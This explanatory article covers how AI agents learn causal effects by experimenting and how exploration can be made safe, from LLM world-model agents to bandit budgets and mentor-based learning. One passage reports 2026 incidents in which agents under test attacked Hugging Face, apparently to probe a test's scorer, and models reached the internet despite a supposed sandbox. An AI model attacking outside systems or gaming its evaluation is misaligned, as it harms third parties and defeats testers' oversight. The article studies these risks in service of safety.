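1. The language model writes a program that predicts what each action will do and what will earn a reward.
2. The system checks the program against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction was wrong, the language model repairs the program.
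3. The agent uses the program to look for a sequence of actions that should earn a reward, and tries it. If the plan fails, the agent has found a mistake in the program.
4. The agent can also test actions whose effects are uncertain, even if they don't seem to lead to a reward.

The last step is important because a program cannot plan a route that depends on a rule it doesn't contain. To choose these tests, the system keeps a tally of what happened to each type of object after each action. In a deterministic game, mixed results mean that the tally has combined situations that differ in some important way. Suppose that pushing a block moved it on five of ten attempts. The system looks for a feature that would explain this, such as the block's colour, and divides the tally accordingly. Each group then gets a priority for further testing:

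$$\text{priority} = 1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common result}}{1 + \text{number of attempts}}$$

If all five red blocks moved and all five blue ones stayed still, the formula would give the ten blocks a priority of 1 − 5/11 = 0.55 before they are split by colour, and each colour a priority of 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 afterwards. A green block that the agent has pushed only once would have a priority of 0.5, so the agent should test green blocks next.

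This would not work as well in a random environment. If pushes succeeded half the time by chance, the priority would stay near 0.5 forever, and the agent would have the same trouble as an agent watching coin tosses on a screen. Courtis and colleagues say that random environments would require significant changes to the system.

In the researchers' own runs on the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% by itself and 78.4% as part of OPINE-World, which completed 20 games. Without the tally, OPINE-World scored 58.2% and completed 12. In two games, the agent without the tally kept repeating similar moves and never tested something it needed to know about. Adding random exploration did not provide enough useful evidence and often disrupted the agent's plans after the agent had learned the rules.

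The drop of about 20 percentage points suggests that targeted exploration matters, but part of it could come from the system interpreting evidence less well without the tally. In a separate study of one game, Courtis and colleagues gave different versions of the system the same recorded evidence, and the version with the tally wrote programs that predicted unseen steps better.

The larger gain, from 1.5% to 58.2%, came from the rest of the system. These figures are not directly comparable with the Foundation's verified scores, which come from a different set of games.

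### Remembering, planning or experimenting?

If a test uses a kettle and a power switch, a language model can get the right answer by remembering how kettles work, even if its experiments are useless. Samiei and colleagues called their active objects "nexioms" so that people would not rely on what they knew about similar tasks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* cites a 2024 finding that language models do much worse on causal questions about events after their training data ended. This suggests that memory accounts for some of their success on questions about earlier events.

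OPINE-World's score probably doesn't come from memory of the particular games, because the same language model scored only 1.5% by itself. The researchers also cut off its access to the internet and the games' source code. The model's general knowledge could still have helped it suggest sensible rules to test.

Better planning is harder to rule out. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a conference paper released in October 2026, study agents that work with several connected systems, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. Their method, CausalCompose, records what changes in one part of the system after an action in another, and uses repeated cases to build a causal graph. Before the agent acts, the method checks whether the action's requirements are met and what it is likely to affect. The researchers compared it with several alternatives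 on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and customer service tasks (τ-bench):

| Tasks completed | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No model of the environment** | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| **Model of what usually follows what** | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| **True causal graph** | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| **CausalCompose** | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Giving the agent the true causal graph hardly helped with household tasks. In all three settings, agents with the true graph did worse than those using CausalCompose, which had to work out the graph from evidence. CausalCompose's advantage more likely came from making the agent check its actions, since its causal knowledge could not have been more accurate than the true graph. In another comparison on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true graph from 45% to 75%, with no change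 to the graph.

Song and Cai describe these results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings, and give no confidence intervals for them. They also prove that with enough trials, their method will find every real link between the parts of a system, but they don't prove a limit on the number of false links. The proof uses a rule that accepts a link after one successful trial, so if coincidence produced an apparent response in 1% of trials, 100 trials would create a false link 63% of the time. In practice, the method also checks whether responses have a consistent direction and delay.

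Researchers can isolate the value of better experiments by training the same model on data from different experiments. Su, Hu and colleagues did this in *Software World Models* (October 2026) with a small language model that writes code. A change to one program can break others that depend on it, even when the changed program passes its own tests. The researchers made changes in simulated software systems, ran everything to see what broke, and trained the model on the results. They could also restore a system to its earlier state and try several changes from the same starting point.

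The researchers built one set of training data from random changes. For another, they started with 60 random changes and then favoured changes that met three criteria: several trained models disagreed about the result, their predictions differed from a map of known dependencies, and similar changes were rare in the data so far. A formula made these choices, so the comparison measures the value of targeted experiments, not the language model's skill at designing them.

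A model trained on 100 records, only 40 of them targeted, was better than one trained on 100 random records at predicting which programs would break. It scored 0.529 against 0.399, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed breakages and false alarms. Su and colleagues then tested trained models as coding agents on 40 new tasks, using a score that fell when programs broke or the agent made unnecessary repairs. Targeted data also gave the larger improvement on these tasks, with both 100 and 200 records.

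At 360 records, the order reversed. The average score was 0.721 without this training, 0.765 with targeted data and 0.772 with random data. Both kinds of data clearly helped, but the researchers calculated confidence intervals only for the improvement over the untrained agent, not for the difference between the two, so the small reversal could easily be chance. By then, random changes had covered enough of what the agent needed to know, so careful selection helped most when the agent could run only a few experiments.

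## What harm can an agent's experiments do?

The game players and coding agents that benefited from targeted tests worked in puzzle games and simulated software, where the worst outcome of an experiment was a lost game or a broken copy of the software. In a hospital or on a road, some experiments would kill someone. Positivity requires every action to have some chance of being tried, so an agent that must learn every action's effect from its own experience has to try the dangerous ones too.

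An agent doesn't always need to learn the effects of every action. As Dawid and Didelez pointed out, evaluating one strategy requires data only on the actions the agent might take under that strategy. For example, a self-driving car that will never drive off a bridge doesn't need data on what happens if it does. But the car can leave that action out only if it or its designers already know it is dangerous.

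### How long does an exploring agent survive?

Suppose an agent has ten actions, one of which destroys it. It usually takes the best action it knows, which is never the fatal one, but 1% of the time it draws one of the ten at random. Its chance of drawing the fatal action at any one step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

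The agent could explore less as time goes on. The table compares three schedules. The last column gives the average number of times that exploration would lead the agent to try each action in a million steps, if nothing cut the run short:

| Chance of exploring at step $t$ | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 1,000,000 steps | Exploratory trials of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | almost 0% | 1,000 |
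| $1/t$ | 47% | 24% | 1.4 |
| $1/t^2$ | 84% | 84% | 0.16 |

With the last schedule, the agent will probably survive forever, but only because it hardly explores. If $p_t$ is the chance of drawing the fatal action at step $t$, the chance of never drawing it is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\dots$, which is above zero only if the sum of all the $p_t$ is finite. Because the agent draws all ten actions equally often, that sum is also the average number of exploratory trials of each harmless action. So an agent that explores like this has no chance of surviving forever if it keeps testing its harmless actions without limit.

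An agent also cannot safely use trial and error to measure a small risk of death. To be 95% confident that an action kills it less than once in 1,000 times, an agent would have to take the action about 3,000 times and survive every time. If the true risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 95% chance of dying before it finishes, and only other agents could learn from its death.

### Why a guarantee of success can lead to destruction

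The agent with ten actions explored blindly, but no method of exploring can both keep an agent out of danger and guarantee that it ends up acting optimally in every environment of a very broad class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. These environments may have hidden states, rules that change over time, and traps the agent cannot escape. The agent cannot start over after a mistake.

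Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$, given the record $h_t$, is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from then on:

$$V^\pi(h_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \dots \mid h_t\right]}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots}$$

The weights $\gamma$ usually shrink with time, so near rewards count for more than distant ones. $V^*(h_t)$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the gap $V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t)$ shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows periods with a large gap as long as they become rare.

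Both standards are lenient in that they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. A robot that has fallen into a cellar and can't climb out meets them if it eventually does as well as it can inside the cellar. Regret is stricter, because it would include the reward lost to the fall for the rest of the run.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the two standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* and proved that no agent of the kind they considered could meet the strong one. Cohen and colleagues list later agents that meet one standard or the other. One of these agents uses a form of Thompson sampling that draws a whole possible environment at random, rather than a win rate for each machine.

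The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called *No Heaven*: the value never approaches 1, so the agent can't secure almost perfect rewards for ever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as stepping off a ledge, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing at the edge. Suppose that the agent steps off exactly twice, survives, and never does it again.
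2. Imagine a second environment that is the same as the real one until the agent steps off for the third time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent never steps off a third time, so its experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1 by stepping off whenever it returned to the edge. By No Heaven, its actual value stays below that, so the gap never closes. But the second environment also belongs to the class, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.
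5. The same argument works for any other number in place of two. If the agent keeps coming back to the edge, it must therefore step off infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the *Try Everything Lemma*, and extend it one step at a time to behaviours that last for several steps.
6. Now suppose that some recurring situation gives the agent a way to destroy itself with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, it tries this again and again. Its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

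The agent can survive only if these opportunities stop recurring. So, with probability 1, it is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that reaches this point *incapacitated*. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it covers only dangers that arise in a lasting share of all steps.

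Whether such a loss of opportunity would leave an agent "incapacitated" is a matter of judgment. A chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot would lose a huge amount of ability, because so many ordinary objects and actions can be deadly. The theorem also sets no time limit. If the dangerous situation comes up only once a century, the agent may survive for longer than anyone cares about.

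The proof holds for any event that the agent's full record could reveal, not just the agent's own destruction. Such events include somebody else's death.

### Does anybody need to be that certain?

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. His caution was sensible, but an agent that never tries the jump is not asymptotically optimal.

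This suggests that the standard is too strict. The second environment in the proof is absurd, because nobody has any reason to think that a third step off a ledge brings endless reward. But a guarantee for every environment has to hold in the absurd ones too. However much evidence the agent collects, some environment in the class is consistent with all of it and still gives a perfect reward for the next attempt.

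An agent can instead give each environment a probability and choose the policy with the best average result. Such a *Bayes-optimal* agent can neglect an environment it considers sufficiently improbable. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from that step on. At first, the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, a 50% chance that it never will, and a 25% chance that it will start to later. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

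If the agent tries the second action once at the start, and goes back to the first if it gets no reward, the value of this plan is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This is more than the 0.5 it would get by never trying the second action, so it should explore. Suppose it tries the second action again at step 100 and still gets no reward. The probability that this action will never give a reward is now about 99%, and one more attempt is worth at most 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent should stop exploring for good. If the second action starts to give rewards at step 5,000, the agent will never find out, and will keep getting half the reward it could.

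Cohen and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to stop exploring when the risk is not worth taking. But Bayes-optimal agents are not always cautious. Suppose an agent earning a reward of 0.5 per step finds a button that will either raise its reward to 1 per step forever or destroy the agent, leaving it with zero reward. If the agent puts the chance of destruction at 40%, pressing the button gives an expected reward of 0.6 per step, so it presses. How much danger the agent accepts depends on the probabilities it starts with and on how the harm affects its reward.

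The theorem therefore shows that designers can't promise both eventual optimality in every computable environment and lasting safety in a dangerous one, not that every agent that explores is doomed. Designers have to give up the promise of optimality in some environments or supply knowledge from outside. Cohen and colleagues supply outside knowledge by letting a trusted mentor do the exploring.

### Mistakes that an agent can't take back

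Many theoretical results avoid the conflict by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, which makes every loss temporary. For example, when the colour-blind learner presses the worse button, its next press is unaffected.

An agent that makes an irreversible mistake also loses what it would have earned later. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step over 10,000 steps. It loses 9,900 points if it makes a fatal mistake at step 100, but only 100 points if it makes the same mistake at step 9,900. Agents usually explore most at the beginning, when they know the least and would lose the most points from a fatal mistake.

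Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption that mistakes are recoverable more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of random noise often does only slightly worse than expected, but one designed as if every mistake could be undone ignores the mistakes that can't be.

Whether a loss is recoverable also depends on who bears it. A company that wrecks one of its 1,000 test cars has lost 0.1% of its fleet and can use the recording to train the other 999. For the company, the crash is like one bad episode among many, but anyone killed in it cannot recover. If the learning program's reward counts only repairs and late arrivals, it leaves out deaths, so the program can predict its reward perfectly and still be wrong about which experiments are worth running.

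### People who never agreed to take part

*Safe exploration* is the effort to minimise harm from an algorithm's learning process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risks of exploration to those of releasing an untested system into the world, and gives self-driving cars as an example. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Two years earlier, a Tesla Model S was in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, while its Autopilot was on.

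Uber was experimenting by putting an unproven system on a public road to see how it performed, though the car itself was not trying out random manoeuvres. Unlike the Tesla's driver, who had chosen the car and its driver assistance, the woman in Tempe had not chosen to be part of the test.

*Experiments and Consent* (2019), an essay written after criticism of Uber's tests, quotes an objector who says self-driving research breaks the basic rules of research ethics because the people on the road have not given informed consent. The essay argues in reply that consent is customary in medicine and academic research but not in most other fields, where organisations constantly run experiments to learn the effects of their actions.

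The reply is right about the custom, which also makes practical sense because nobody can ask everyone who might cross a road for consent. Learner drivers also practise among people who never agreed to it, and most societies accept this because the law limits the risk, for instance by requiring an experienced driver in the car. But that comparison also supports the objection, because if bystanders can't consent, someone other than the experimenter has to decide how much risk they should bear. A company that wants the data is badly placed to make that decision.

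Experiments cost little online, and there are many people to run them on. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) describes platforms with many users as ideal laboratories, and notes that some mix fairly random suggestions with personalised ones to see what happens. It also cites Puschmann and Bozdag, who stress that such experiments are common and often benefit the people in them. A user who sees the worse of two page layouts for a day loses very little, and without the experiment the company might have given everyone the worse layout permanently.

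Exploration can do more harm when the suggestions concern something important. Suppose a health service with 10 million users explores at the same rate as the agent with ten actions. Each day, it gives 1% of its users one of ten pieces of advice at random, and one of the ten is harmful. The service then gives harmful advice to 10,000 people a day. Its average result hardly changes, because the other 99.9% of users don't receive that advice, so a learning program that tracks only the average is unlikely to stop.

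Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, consider the ethical questions urgent because systems that experiment autonomously are moving into services that large populations depend on, including transport and health. A review board can read a person's plan for an experiment before it begins, but there may be no such plan when a program chooses a new experiment for every user. The board would then have to judge the rule the program uses to choose.

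Even published AI papers often omit details of how participants were treated. According to *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), about 12% of papers at recent meetings of AAAI and 6% at NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, collected original data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers gave details of ethical review, informed consent or payment, though some of the researchers may have taken these steps without mentioning them.

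Asking for consent also limits what an experiment can show, though this limit doesn't harm the people who refuse. If a service assigns advice at random among volunteers, the comparison shows how the advice affects people like them. Those who refused may be sicker or more cautious, and the advice may affect them differently.

### When the test environment is not sealed

A simulator or an isolated computer can remove the conflict between experimenting and avoiding harm, but only if the agent's actions have no effect outside it. The agent can then try anything without harming bystanders, and its designers can restart it after a disaster.

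In several cases in 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems that their testers believed were out of reach. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research nonprofit METR, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal answers. In response to OpenAI's July disclosure of the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. The model's instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected it. Calling any of this experimentation is an interpretation, since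 the agents were also trying to pass their tests. The cases matter for agents that learn by acting because an action that is harmless inside a test environment may do harm if the environment is wrongly assumed to be isolated.

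## How can an agent learn causal effects with fewer and safer experiments?

An agent in a properly isolated simulator can crash a car a thousand times without hurting anyone, but it learns only how the simulator behaves. If the designers left out ice, practicing there won't teach the agent about ice. Practice is still useful, because finding a good policy can take millions of attempts even when the transition model is already written down.

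How well the results carry over depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose that in every situation, the simulator's probability for any next event is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. At each step, a simulated trip and a real one then have at most a chance of $\varepsilon$ of parting ways. Over $H$ steps, the chance that a given policy crashes can differ between the simulator and the road by at most

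$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H \leq H\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and a trip takes 100 steps, the difference can be as large as 9.5 percentage points, so a policy that never crashes in the simulator might crash on almost one real trip in ten. To guarantee at most one extra crash per 1,000 trips, the designers would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001. Only real driving can show that the simulator is that accurate, and confirming that a single kind of accident is rarer than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without one.

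Designers can rely less on a simulator's accuracy by building many versions of it, for example with roads that grip well or badly. They then have to assume only that the real road resembles one of the versions. The agent can find out which one by braking gently on an empty road, a much smaller experiment than learning to drive there from scratch.

A simulator also can't prepare an agent for situations that nobody thought to include. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet such situations in the real world. The agent then needs a way to learn there without making a fatal mistake.

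### Exploring only where return is possible

People learning dangerous skills often stay close to safety. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe a beginner with a radio-controlled helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground and puts it straight back down. Careful skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift back up.

Moldovan and Abbeel turn this caution into a rule. The agent starts at home and may have to return at any moment. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever it has to return, it has a way of doing so that succeeds with an overall probability of at least $\delta$. The agent calculates this probability from its *belief*, the probability it assigns to each possible transition model.

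An action can be unsafe even if a way home exists under every model. Suppose an agent climbs into a cave with one exit, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong passage is fatal. Every possible cave has a way out, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

The agent also can't simply average the models. Suppose the gate behind it is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. The average model gives each push a 50% chance of opening the gate, so an agent using it would expect to get through after a few tries, even though there is a 50% chance that no number of pushes will work.

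Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large problems. Their agent therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly:

1. Average the possible transition models, but subtract a penalty for each move whose result is uncertain.
2. Find the return policy with the best chance of reaching home after these penalties.
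3. Among the exploration policies that keep this chance at $\delta$ or higher, choose the one that should reveal the most.
4. Take one step, update the belief and plan again.

The penalties guarantee that the agent never underestimates the risk, as long as its belief is sound, but they can also make the agent too cautious. In one of the grid worlds tested, it overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

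Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using a real height map of an area 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain had fallen:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
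| **98%** | 7,680 |
| **90%** | 12,660 |
| **70%** | 35,975 |
| **None** | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Lowering the requirement from 98% to 70% let the rover learn almost five times as much, but meant accepting up to a 30% chance that it would never get home. With a requirement of 100%, it could not explore safely at all. These figures come from a single area, and the unrestricted rover would have less trouble in a landscape without craters.

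The rover could plan its return only because it had information about places before it went there. The map from orbit gave it approximate heights, and its simulated cameras measured the ground ahead. If the map were badly wrong, the 98% figure would be wrong too. The rover also avoids places it could enter but not leave, so it learns nothing about them from experience, however valuable that information might be.

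### Growing a safe area from a safe start

A different kind of prior knowledge is that a measurable safety quantity changes only gradually from place to place, as Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Suppose a robot on a frozen pond needs ice at least 10 cm thick. It measures 16 cm where it stands, with an error of at most 1 cm, and its designers know that the thickness changes by at most 2 cm per metre. The ice must be thick enough anywhere within $(16 - 1 - 10)/2 = 2.5$ metres. The robot can walk 2 metres, measure again and extend the safe area from there.

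In general, let $l(s')$ be the lowest plausible value of the safety quantity at a place $s'$ that the agent already counts as safe. Let $h$ be the minimum safe value, $d$ the distance between two places, and $L$ the fastest possible rate of change. A new place $s$ counts as safe if

$$l(s') - L \times d(s, s') \geq h$$

The SafeMDP algorithm also requires that the agent can reach the new place and return by a safe route. Among the safe places where a measurement might enlarge the safe area, it picks the one with the most uncertain value and sends the agent there by the shortest safe path. It stops when none of these places has a very uncertain value.

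Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, the agent never enters an unsafe place. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds essentially every safe place it can reach and return from without crossing unsafe ground.

The test of SafeMDP used a smaller piece of the same Martian landscape, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater and a hill too steep to climb. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that did not plan its return soon got stuck, and a random explorer attempted an unsafe move. Another version, which did not look for measurements that would enlarge the safe area, stayed safe but explored only a small part.

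The full guarantee does not apply to the test. The researchers tuned the smoothness settings to the terrain and used a less cautious safety margin than their theorem requires, because the required margin would have slowed exploration. Their agent also already knew where each move would take it and had to learn only which moves were safe. More recent research, such as *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), studies systems whose response to an action is partly random.

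The robot on the pond would stop at a strip of thin ice even if one jump would get it across, so it would never learn about the thick ice on the far side.

### Keeping losses within a budget

Many experiments can't destroy the agent but could still cause unacceptable losses. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. Each day the company uses its default version, it gains a little room to experiment.

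Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward of the default action and $\alpha$ the fraction that the company is willing to lose. After $t$ rounds, the budget is the total expected reward of the actions taken so far, minus the minimum the company will accept:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} - (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0$$

The agent has to keep its budget, $Z_t$, at zero or above in every round. It first picks the action it would try if there were no budget limit, judging each action by the high end of its plausible range. It then calculates the budget that would remain if every estimate were at the low end of its range. If the result is not negative, the agent tries the action. Otherwise, it uses the default.

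Suppose $\mu_0$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 10%, and an untried action might earn nothing. Each default round adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget, and a trial could use up 0.45, so the agent must use the default nine times before its first trial. If the new action is fairly good, the agent needs fewer default rounds before later trials.

With high probability, the agent satisfies the limit in every round. With $K$ alternative actions, the limit adds regret at most proportional to $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid roughly this much extra regret in the worst case. Saving up the whole budget before experimenting freely is much worse, because it multiplies the guaranteed regret by a factor proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in this example.

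Wu and colleagues also ran simulations in which the default earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With a 10% limit, the cautious agent's average regret eventually came close to that of an agent with no limit.

The limit applies to expected totals, so an unlucky run can still fall below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives, for uses such as health care and investment. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) returns to expected totals, but covers defaults of unknown value that change with the situation. It lets the designers grant a fixed reserve that the agent may use for experiments from the start. Under this scheme, old data can improve the agent's estimates but don't add to its budget.

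None of these limits protects individuals. The health service that experimented with harmful advice would stay well within a 10% limit. A budget suits losses that later gains can make up for, and using one requires knowing how much could be lost in a single trial.

### Asking someone who already knows

A mentor can spare the agent a fatal trial by showing it what to do instead. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter combine a mentor with a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst environment it still finds plausible. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They also prove that the agent avoids causing any event of a given kind that has never happened before, with a probability that designers can set as close to 1 as they like.

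The designers don't have to define which events are bad, but the same caution rules out unprecedented good events, such as curing a disease for the first time. The agent also needs to start with a set of possible environments that includes the real one, and Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for this unless the set is very simple.

Plaut and colleagues don't need such a set because they let the agent judge how similar situations are. A single fatal error in a million steps hardly changes an average, so they measure the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of its chances at each step.

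Write $\mu(x, y)$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ for what the mentor would do there. Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice from a similar situation $x'$ is almost as good as advice about the present one:

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \leq L \times \text{distance}(x, x')$$

Even then, if situations can arrive in any order and the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

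Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They measure regret against a mentor who starts in the same place, so irreversible mistakes count in full. They prove that the average loss per step still shrinks to zero in environments with infinitely many states and no restarts, and believe this may be the first such proof.

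Progress can be extremely slow, however. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps when $n = 1$ and about 4 million times as many when $n = 10$. A real agent may learn faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The colour-blind learner could never become independent in this way. Every situation looks the same to it, but the sighted mentor sometimes presses A and sometimes B. Local generalization fails because advice given in one situation can be wrong in another that looks identical to the learner. The learner would have to keep asking, or accept that the door will stay shut on at least 40% of its attempts.

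An agent with a mentor also learns little about actions that the mentor avoids. This keeps the agent safe, but it may never discover a better way to act. Plaut and colleagues mention one exception. Kosoy showed in 2019 that, in environments with finitely many states, the agent can eventually do better than the mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

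### What watching can still tell the agent

A mentor has to be available when the agent needs help, but recordings of people at work are often plentiful. Watching the sighted person rules out some possible effects of pressing A, though it doesn't identify the actual one.

The person presses A on 60% of occasions, and the door opens every time. If something had forced the person to press A on every occasion, those 60% would have gone exactly as they did. On the other 40%, when the person pressed B, nobody knows what A would have done. It might have opened the door every time or never, so the overall effect of A must lie between 60% and 100%. The same reasoning puts the effect of B between 40% and 100%. In general:

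$$P(a, \text{open}) \leq P(\text{open} \mid do(a)) \leq P(a, \text{open}) + 1 - P(a)$$

Gasse and colleagues calculate these bounds for the more fallible person, who sometimes presses the wrong button:

| | Watching the person who is always right | Watching the fallible person | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 60% to 100% | 54% to 84% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% to 100% | 24% to 94% | 40% |

The bounds for the always-right person can't be any tighter, because a watcher would see the same thing with either of two doors. The real door is at the bottom of both ranges, and a door that opens for either button is at the top of both.

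Each range is as wide as the share of occasions on which the person does something else, so watching reveals most about common actions. If drivers make a certain manoeuvre on 1% of occasions, the range for its effect is 99 percentage points wide. Watching careful drivers therefore reveals little about the most dangerous manoeuvres, which they rarely make. Watching also reveals less about a sequence of actions than about each action in it. If the person chooses the action of interest with a probability of 90% at each of ten steps, they complete the whole sequence only 35% of the time, so the range is 65 points wide.

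Bounds like these can never show by themselves that one action is better than another. For A to be certainly better than B, A's lower bound would have to be above B's upper bound. A's lower bound is the share of occasions on which the person pressed A and the door opened. B's upper bound is 1 minus the share on which they pressed B and it stayed shut. Those two shares cannot add up to more than 1, because no occasion counts toward both, so the ranges always overlap or touch.

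Watching can still replace some experiments. Suppose the learner knows from the always-right person that A works at least 60% of the time. It then presses only B and finds that the door opens about 40% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 presses with that result are enough for 95% confidence that B works less than 60% of the time, and so is worse than A. Without watching anyone, the learner would need about 75 presses of each button by the same inequality, or 150 in all. The learner also never has to press A, which would matter if pressing A were dangerous.

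### One model for both kinds of data

The learner could calculate the bounds first and then use them to limit its estimates, as Zhang and Bareinboim have proposed. Gasse and colleagues instead fit a single model to everything the learner has seen and done. The model contains a hidden variable, which may take the place of the light even though the learner has no idea that the light's colour matters. The method has three steps:

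1. Label each episode according to whether the learner acted or watched someone else.
2. Fit one model to all the episodes. The hidden variable, its changes and its effects on what the learner sees must follow the same probabilities in both kinds of episode. Only the policies differ. The other person's actions may depend on the hidden variable, but the learner's own may depend only on its record.
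3. Use the learner's record to estimate how likely each value of the hidden variable is, and average the predicted result of an action over those values.

The last step applies the adjustment formula from the door example, with an inferred variable in place of the light. Unlike the gamblers in the casino example, the person doesn't have to reveal what they intend to do.

For example, the unlucky learner whose twenty presses made the buttons look equally good would estimate from its own data that A works 50% of the time. If it has also watched the fallible person many times, the recordings rule out that estimate because they show that A works at least 54% of the time. The learner then raises its estimate for A to 54% and prefers A.

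Gasse and colleagues prove that the fitted model gives unbiased estimates if the hidden variable can take at least as many values as the environment has states. They also prove that, with unlimited recordings, the model's estimates stay within the bounds even if the learner has hardly acted.

They tested the method on the door and on the choice between the tiger and the treasure. The learner had 512 recorded episodes of a person who performed well but imperfectly, and a varying number of its own. Over 10 runs, it needed fewer of its own episodes to learn to predict the effects of its actions than a learner without recordings or one that treated both kinds of data as the same.

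Further tests varied the person's behaviour, and the method did not always help:

- When the person acted at random, there was no confounding to correct. Simply mixing the data worked better in the tiger problem when the learner had few episodes of its own, probably because the method was looking for a hidden influence that wasn't there.
- When the person never opened the tiger's door, the recordings contained no losses of 100 points. With only one to four episodes of its own, the learner was too optimistic about opening doors.
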